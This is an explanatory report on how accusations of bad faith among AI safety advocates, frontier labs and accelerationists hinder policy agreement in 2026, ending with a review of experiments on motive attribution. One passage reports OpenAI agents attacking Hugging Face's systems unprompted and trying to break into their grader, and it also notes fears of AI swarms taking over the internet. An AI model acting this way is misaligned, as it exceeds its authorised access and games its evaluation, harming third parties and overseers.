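# How accusations of bad faith affect coordination between AI safety advocates, AI labs and accelerationists

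## Who are the camps in the AI dispute, and what would they have to agree on?

The dispute over advanced AI is about how fast companies should build more capable systems and how much control governments should have over them. Three groups do most of the arguing in the United States. Safety advocates think advanced AI may cause catastrophe and want it regulated, tested or slowed. Accelerationists see delay as the greater danger and want AI developed quickly with few new rules. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models.

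Members of these groups often attribute each other's positions to hidden motives such as greed or ideology. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied such judgements, though mostly among ordinary voters. Judging whether their findings apply to the AI dispute first requires stating each position as its holders would. Essays, interviews and press reports supply these positions, but they record the reasons people give in public and don't measure private motives.

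### The case for caution

Safety advocates reason roughly as follows. AI systems are improving quickly and have begun to help build their successors, so progress may speed up. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intended. A system that had other goals and could outwit its overseers could do irreversible damage. Competing firms have a commercial reason to cut short the testing that would reveal the problem. The advocates conclude that governments should act before such systems exist.

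The argument for precaution does not depend on certainty. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer in this camp, wrote that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. For someone who holds that view, even a modest chance of irreversible loss justifies a good deal of precaution.

Advocates also answer the objection that China will not wait. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argues that the US and China should treat AI safety as a shared priority instead of competing for dominance. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a campaign committee that may raise unlimited sums) that supports AI rules. As evidence of the danger, he cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill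 everyone by the end of the decade.

### The case for speed

Accelerationists start from the harm of delay. If AI can speed up medical research, then every year of waiting means deaths from diseases that faster work would have cured. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI slowed but makes the same point. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

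Safety advocates will reply that delay only postpones these benefits, while a catastrophe would end them for good. Accelerationists mostly respond that catastrophe is far less likely than safety advocates think. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic".

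Rivalry with China is the most influential argument in Washington. The Axios reporter Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, sums up President Trump's doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China, and quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins." On this reasoning, American rules bind only American firms, so a pause at home gives the lead to a rival state. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he and Mowshowitz think that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. They disagree with the accelerationists about how large the lead is and how much of it the United States can safely give up.

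The fear of concentrated power deserves more attention than it gets, because it gives even people who take AI's risks seriously a reason to oppose regulation. Rules that only the richest firms can satisfy leave the technology in their hands. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks answered that they were free to slow down themselves. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would not accept a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that replaced product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. The same worry can also apply to the state, since officials who can refuse permission for a model decide what the public may use, and every later government inherits that power.

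Sacks does propose lawsuits and market pressure as a check on the labs. Liability is weak as the only check because it takes effect after the harm, and no firm could pay for a catastrophe larger than its own assets. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability and add regulation.

### Companies that warn and build

Frontier labs puzzle outsiders by selling a technology their leaders describe as dangerous. Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026 explain Anthropic's reasoning. He argues that many actors can build powerful AI, so a careful firm that abstained would leave the field to the others, and that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems. He also argues that a careful firm that succeeds commercially can draw its rivals towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example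 from recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice swayed their choice, and Amodei has seen those companies take more interest in the practice afterwards.

Amodei changed his view of the pace of AI development in September for two reasons. Since the summer, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he thought a pause was pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. He now believes that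 one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, but he still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

Neither of the other groups is fully satisfied with this. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a firm racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety draws its competitors into both races, and that Anthropic's best practice remains badly inadequate. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That is sensible in a plan that needs companies' consent, but it also means that a sincere leader and a merely calculating one could both support the plan, so support reveals little about a leader's motives.

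### More than two sides

The AI dispute is hard to divide into safety advocates on one side, accelerationists on the other and the labs in between. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices, including Sacks, Amodei, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the nationalist politician and broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru.

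Gebru belongs to a group that the three labels leave out: critics of the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter calling on labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted AI controlled but thought the letter drew attention away from present dangers and towards speculative ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the distrust on both sides. Critics of present harms suspect that talk of extinction is hype that benefits the companies, or that it reflects the outlook of an elite rarely affected by ordinary harms. People worried about extinction complain that they get insults instead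 of arguments.

Bristow and colleagues find that the dispute rests on a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. They add that this disagreement affects how readily each side assumes the other is acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will naturally look for another reason why a clever person keeps warning about it. Yet the two groups support many of the same rules, and both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. The essay draws on the published debate, so it can show that such suspicions exist but not how common they are.

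Karpf's reply to Amodei, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), shows the same mixture of agreement and distrust. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation. But he does not want the industry to regulate itself, especially under the head of a company that he says was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Industry is divided too. Basu lists the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI among those calling for restraint, while the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips the labs depend on, advised developers that same September to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to offer people an inspiring future, and warned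 against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

The two American parties don't line up with the camps either. Basu found Republicans divided. Trump is enthusiastic about AI, while Senator Josh Hawley has doubts and is investigating its existential risk. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate and Trump ally, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him of the need to slow down. Among Democrats, Representative Greg Casar has joined the independent senator Bernie Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, while Senator Ruben Gallego has made the much more ordinary request for a select committee with subpoena power.

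### The vocabulary of suspicion

People in the dispute use the term *bad faith* loosely. Here it means arguing for a position for reasons other than those one gives. A lab executive who tells senators that licences will prevent disaster, but privately wants them only to keep out competitors, is acting in bad faith. An executive who believes that licences will prevent disaster and would also profit from them has a conflict of interest, but neither that nor being wrong is bad faith.

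*Motive attribution* is any judgement about why someone acts or argues as they do, whether kind or hostile, correct or mistaken. For example, Basu reports that Trump's allies among venture capitalists see the labs' warnings as a ploy to win favourable rules. They are accusing the labs of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry, or its largest firms, shapes rules to suit itself. If large companies lobbied for a compulsory audit costing 20 million dollars because they could easily pay for it and a start-up could not, that would be capture, even if the audits also made AI safer.

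*Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of people on the other side, rather than disagreement with their policies. For example, a voter may agree with a neighbour about tax but still hate the idea of a daughter marrying someone from the neighbour's party. Bristow and colleagues warn that AI could follow the same path as climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic, where opinions hardened and people split into opposing blocs. They infer this from other disputes and did not measure hostility between the AI camps.

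People who dislike each other can still form a *policy coalition*, meaning people and groups who act together for a policy whether or not they share reasons. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, formed a small one in 2026 to support a plan requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

The last term, *preemption*, means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an example, a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

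### What the parties would have to agree on

Much of what safety advocates want requires a federal law. Ordinary bills need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, more than either party holds. They then need the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely decides what comes to a vote there. He said in September that he would recall the House if he had a solution to put before it, and cautioned against rules that Congress did not yet understand.

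Such a law would probably be a trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with preemption of state laws. Safety advocates would gain a regulator that could block a release, and companies would answer to fewer sets of rules. It is uncertain whether enough people on each side would find the trade worthwhile. Mowshowitz would accept only the narrowest preemption for the most advanced models, Amodei wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed, and Sacks opposes an approval regime altogether. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that negotiations had stalled.

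A common safety standard doesn't require Congress, but every firm near the frontier must agree to it, because a company that skips the tests can release its model sooner than those that run them. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less formally as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

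A lab can adopt some parts of a standard without waiting for others to agree. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees before other labs had agreed to do so. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But they can reassure only people who trust them, and Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei names as an example.

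A limit on speed would be the hardest thing to agree on. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and its lead, and the danger hardly falls because its rivals carry on. Sacks disputes this, telling the two companies asking for a slower pace that they are the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He has a point, but only until the next competitor catches up. After that, the other labs would have to agree as well. The government would also have to be involved, because competitors who agree to restrain their own output risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would require official support. Eventually China would have to agree too, and each country would need a way to check that the other is complying.

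Each of these agreements could fail for reasons unrelated to suspicion. A senator who believes that catastrophe is very unlikely and that delay leads to deaths has good reason to vote against a speed limit, even if he thinks every safety advocate is honest. A company that wants above all to win will not slow down because its critics become more polite. This report tests the narrower claim that accusations of bad faith prevent agreements that the parties' real aims would allow. For that to be true, there must be some bargain that the parties would accept if they believed each other's stated reasons, and it must have failed because they did not.

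## What motives do the camps ascribe to one another?

Prominent people in the AI dispute have often publicly named opponents they distrust. Posts, podcasts and press reports since 2023 show what they were willing to say, which may differ from what they believed. These sources also overrepresent powerful people, because reporters quote a president's insults more readily than a campaigner's.

### Baptists, bootleggers and enemies

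On 6 June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the fear of AI as a moral panic with two kinds of promoter, which he named after supporters of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers did because they sold it illegally. In the AI version, the Baptists are the missionaries who spread the panic and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

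So far the scheme allows that many safety advocates are honest. But Andreessen thought the Baptists' position so extreme that he would break his usual habit and "question their motives as well". He complained that they could not say what evidence would prove them wrong, and that their position was already leading to calls for violence. The first complaint is reasonable to make about any theory, but it is evidence of a weak argument and reveals little about why someone makes it.

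In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that "our enemies are not bad people—but rather bad ideas". He then listed names under which he believed a "mass demoralization campaign" had attacked technology for sixty years, including existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this "a literal enemies list" and judged that it spoiled a powerful argument about the harm done by slowing innovation. Andreessen also wrote that impeding AI "is a form of murder", which 404 Media quoted in its headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. His reasoning is the usual accelerationist point that people die when technology is delayed. But murder implies intent, so the word turns a disagreement about forecasts into an accusation about character.

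Critics questioned Andreessen's motives in return. His firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and the newsletter Disconnect described his June essay as "a new story to fill the void" after the crypto collapse.

### Sacks, Clark and regulatory capture

Vice President JD Vance raised the bootlegger charge in Paris in February 2025, when he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

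Eight months later David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, aimed the charge at Anthropic alone. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, posted an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also gave it most of the blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

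The two men had a real policy conflict. The White House had wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed as "too blunt." After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. No other major lab publicly supported the bill.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he told Bloomberg Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. He said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and had backed the California law only because Congress had not acted. He also thought simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. The thresholds were his most direct reply to Sacks, because a rule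 that exempts small firms is a poor way to crush them.

Within a week the argument had moved from what Anthropic stood to gain to which political side it was on. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the exchange. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said had long been allied with the left and was angry at losing influence. Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm holds a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" and accused unnamed other labs of decisions that "clearly disregard safety". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Amodei published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic, in which he made a point of agreeing with Vance.

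Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, noting that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests themselves and that Anthropic professed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The same article quoted a harsher view from Liron Shapira, a commentator on the safety side, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but still considered the company hypocritical. In his view, a firm that treats the danger as manageable while building the technology makes it acceptable for anybody to build it.

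A broader version of the charge appeared in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reported the exchange that followed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions in the rules it had supported. Sacks replied that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

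That reply comes close to stating the disagreement fairly. Both men could accept it as a description of a dispute about concentrated power, and it doesn't mention anyone's profits. Yet Sacks made it in the same quarrel in which he repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected its critics of serving a rival and used legal powers to investigate. In early August 2025, it subpoenaed Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had helped to draft SB 53.

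Calvin went public that October. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* covers both sides. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, and for details of Encode's funders and its contacts with Elon Musk. OpenAI and Musk were in a lawsuit at the time, and Calvin said the company had used it as a "pretext" to "intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

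Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had sided with Musk early in the litigation and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He said that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure.

The Midas Project, another group that had questioned the restructuring, received a nearly identical demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if the company had asked. He guessed that OpenAI might have wanted to bury the group in paperwork while state officials were deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

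Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, sided partly with critics of the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also thought that Musk was "certainly out to get us". The public quarrel between OpenAI and the advocacy groups made it hard to hold both views.

### Greed, blasphemy and paid influencers

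Accusations against accelerationists and the AI industry more often concern money. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including the activist Laura Loomer, opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The subtitle asked whether somebody was paying them. The similar wording suggests a common source, but influencers can also copy a message they like without being paid.

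A looser group of critics suspects more than greed. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes "AI populists", who see AI as the product of "out-of-touch billionaires" and think its real purposes are layoffs and surveillance. They don't necessarily believe that AI will escape human control, and many would have little in common with Encode or Anthropic.

A religious version of the charge comes from the American right. A leading figure in Trump's MAGA movement told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the AI industry was engaged in one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Like the accusation that safety advocates are a cult, this portrays the opponent as a believer in something monstrous.

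### September 2026: a resignation and a "psy op"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and that he would no longer work in AI.

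Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

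Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By 25 September, Coxon's thread had 173 million views.

Other people saw an organised operation. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called the thread "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) gives his reasons. Accounts belonging to "doomers", a hostile name for people who think AI may well cause extinction, had spread the thread in its first minutes. Some of those people depended on charitable networks funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are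 also investors in Anthropic. The thread had also appeared within days of Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and most of the members of Congress who then called for action were Democrats.

Thayer's observations are consistent with a coordinated operation, but also with ordinary political activity. People who fear extinction would be the first to share such a thread even if nobody had organised them. More than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed slowing frontier AI development in July, so Coxon's worry was already common among his colleagues.

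Musk replied to Thayer that "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been in preparation for a long time, and that the resignation was "just the match that lit the fire". "Psy op" is short for "psychological operation", the military term for manipulating what an enemy believes. Musk owns a frontier lab, and that month he joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in endorsing some way of pacing AI development. He thought the alarm was manufactured but still supported what the alarmed people were asking for.

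Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts also suggested a coordinated "psyop", which they linked to the election season and to the threat open-source models posed to the leading labs. Sacks had for some time described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of well-funded groups that included former Biden officials.

On 13 September, speaking in Ireland, President Trump blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces". Basu (2026) reported the remark in *I am the Hoax Buster* but could not tell whom he meant. The next day Trump posted repeatedly on his social network, Truth Social. Basu described the posts as denouncing a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and the president's legacy. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from him on stage at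 the *All-In* summit, and Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

In one of those posts, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He and his ally Sacks agreed that the labs' stated reasons could not be the real ones, but Trump's question assumes that strict rules would ruin the labs, while Sacks's theory of regulatory capture assumes that such rules would protect them.

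Administration officials have also cast effective altruists as the enemy in a series of memes, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how time and money can do the most good, and parts of it have funded AI safety research for years. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" and "deep-rooted ideology" lay behind the campaign for AI safety. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, noted that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

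Suspicion of Coxon himself continued. On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm, DEY., had been booking his interviews. Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. If the sources were right, he was not fully candid about having help, but he could still have believed his own warning, since sincere people also hire publicists.

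### Counting the attacks

Johnston, the Midas Project founder whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, made the most systematic attempt to measure this backlash. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, he asked whether the hostility was honest scepticism or a campaign with links to the AI industry and the White House.

Johnston ran targeted keyword searches on X with the help of AI tools, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One cast effective altruism as a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third targeted METR, which Amodei had held up as an example of an outside evaluator. Johnston also included the argument that existing liability law can substitute for regulation. He found that all nine had circulated for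 a long time and that each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House, including Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and Leading The Future, an industry-backed political group. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, and by a few left-wing commentators who dismiss safety fears as hype. He acknowledged that safety groups are well funded and also deserve scepticism. He concluded that the charge of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

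The evidence is enough to show that these attacks were numerous and grew quickly in September, but not that the accelerationist side attacks more than the other. Johnston chose search terms to find hostility to safety advocates, and he made no matching count of posts calling accelerationists greedy or reckless. He is also a party to the dispute, because he heads a group that campaigns against one of the labs.

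The spike is hard to interpret because Coxon's thread got many people talking about AI, and posts on nearly any AI topic probably rose that week. Johnston's charts show how often the selected accounts used each line of attack. To distinguish a campaign from a general surge, he would have needed to compare those counts with how much the same accounts were posting about AI overall. Allies who read the same news can also post the same thing on the same day without instructions.

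Not all 10,000 posts are accusations of bad faith. The claim that liability law is enough is a policy argument, and a safety advocate can answer it by explaining why lawsuits come too late. Counting it as an attack alongside "doomer cult" obscures a difference that is important to anyone who wants the two sides to negotiate.

### Money, power, ideology and identity

Most of the accusations fall into four types, according to the motive that the accuser supplies. The table gives examples of each.

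| Type | Against safety advocates and labs that warn | Against accelerationists and the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Labs spread fear to win rules that rivals cannot afford (Sacks, October 2025) | Somebody may be paying influencers to oppose a chip bill (Johnston, January 2026) |
| Power | Anthropic wants to be one of two parties deciding who gets powerful AI (Baker, August 2026) | The real purpose of AI is surveillance and control (AI populists) |
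| Ideology | The safety movement is "dystopian" (Michael, September 2026) | AI development is "blasphemous" (a MAGA figure, to Woolf) |
| Identity | Safety groups belong to the left (Krishnan, October 2025) | AI's backers are "out-of-touch billionaires" (AI populists) |

Accusations about money are the easiest to check, because payments leave records. They include the most common claim made against the labs in September 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to excite investors before selling shares. But a conflict of interest does not prove bad faith. Hoffman's firm had money in Anthropic when he praised the company, and he may well have been sincere.

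Accusations of seeking power are harder to judge, since someone may want to control AI out of sincere fear of what others would do with it. Amodei's support for rules on the most capable models looks like ambition to Sacks and caution to Hubinger.

Accusing people of ideology usually implies that they are sincere. Calling safety advocates a cult therefore contradicts calling their warnings a hoax, unless the leaders are deceiving the followers. Andreessen separated the two ideas by distinguishing sincere "Baptists" from self-interested "bootleggers", but in September 2026 the same officials and commentators often made both accusations at once.

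Accusations about a group's identity are the hardest to answer, because no change to a bill will satisfy someone who objects that the group is woke or that its members are billionaires. People also easily combine different types of accusation. In his reading of Coxon's thread, Thayer brought in investors' money, the Democrats' hopes of power and the doomers' beliefs within a few posts.

Coxon's accusation against the labs fits none of the four well. Without accusing Anthropic's researchers of hiding their reasons, he claimed that they feared a catastrophe, said so, and kept building AI because they expected somebody else to build it if they didn't. Hubinger, one of those researchers, agreed with him about the danger and stayed in his job.

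## What do experiments show about how people judge their opponents' motives?

Psychologists have studied how people judge motives they can't see, and whether they judge opponents by the standard they apply to themselves. The participants were mostly ordinary citizens and paid online volunteers, who gave opinions about political parties, wars, fundraisers and shopkeepers. None of them judged anyone in the AI dispute, so applying these findings to Sacks or Amodei is an inference. No experiment can settle whether Anthropic's executives or the president's advisers mean what they say.

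### Love for us, hatred for them

The best-known result is the motive attribution asymmetry, people's tendency to attribute their own side's part in a conflict to love of their group and the other side's to hatred. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) named it in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, which reports five studies of 995 Israelis, 1,266 Palestinians and probably 616 Americans. The abstract gives 661 Americans, probably a transposition, since the two American samples add up to 616.

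The participants in the first study were 285 Democrats and Republicans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Half rated their own party and half rated the opposing one. They rated how much each of six feelings motivated the party when it came into conflict with the other, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The love score combined empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own people, and the hate score combined dislike, indifference and hatred towards people in the other party.

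The next two studies were about a violent conflict. Interviewers questioned representative samples of Israelis by telephone and of Palestinians at home. They asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. For each group of supporters, every participant rated whether the supporters' love of their own side was a reason, and whether their hatred of the other side was, on a scale from 1 (certainly no) to 4 (certainly yes).

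| Who judged | Whom they judged | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Americans (scale 1 to 7) | Their own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | The opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

The American figures are milder than the name of the effect suggests. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant thought opponents had mixed motives that leaned somewhat toward hostility, a much milder judgment than Musk's "psy op". When the interviewers in the Middle East made people choose one motive, the answers were starker, with 90% of Israelis attributing Palestinian support for the rockets to hatred and 83% of Palestinians saying the same of Israeli support for the bombing.

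Palestinians also rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love, so people do not always flatter their own group. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a group with less power may find it more normal to express anger.

Israelis and Palestinians gave opposite accounts of the same people's motives, so at least one account must be wrong. The study's design can't show which, and Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error. Hatred is sometimes the correct explanation. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had football fans and party supporters play games for money against rivals. They found that hostility to the other group can be a real motive, especially where the enmity is strong and the quarrel is a moral one.

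### The link with refusing to negotiate

The fourth study asked another 498 Israelis about the typical Palestinian's motives. Waytz and colleagues scored how strongly each person attributed those motives to hatred rather than love. Israelis with higher scores were less willing to negotiate over borders, Jerusalem and refugees, and less inclined to vote for a peace deal. They were also more likely to think that Palestinians could not change.

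These relationships were modest. The correlation with willingness to negotiate was −0.23, so the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Believing that the other side acts from hatred may make people less willing to negotiate, but people who have already decided against concessions also have a reason to believe it.

In the paper's supplement, Waytz and colleagues analyze the two motives separately. Participants who saw more hatred were less willing to negotiate (−0.32), and those who saw more love were also slightly less willing (−0.11). It makes sense that an opponent's love for his own people would do little to reassure people he is firing rockets at. The supplement also reports that asking some participants to imagine a typical Palestinian's life, or that person's pain at the death of a loved one, had no effect on the motives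 they named.

### What a twelve-dollar prize changed

The fifth study tested whether people would judge opponents differently if they could win money for accuracy. Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans, leaving out moderates, to rate both parties on the seven-point scale. The researchers told everyone they would compare the answers about the opposing party with what its members had said about themselves, and told half the participants that the most accurate would win $12.

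Participants who could not win the prize rated the opposing party's motives at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Those who could win it rated love higher than hate, at 4.70 against 4.35. They were also more optimistic that the parties could reach agreements (3.52 against 3.14, out of 7) and slightly less inclined to think that their opponents could never change.

Their willingness to negotiate rose slightly, but by an amount that chance could easily produce. Americans who saw more hatred in the other party reported about the same willingness to negotiate with it as other Americans did (the correlation was −0.05). Waytz and colleagues write in the paper's significance statement that the asymmetry increases unwillingness to negotiate, but their only support for this is a correlation in the Israeli survey.

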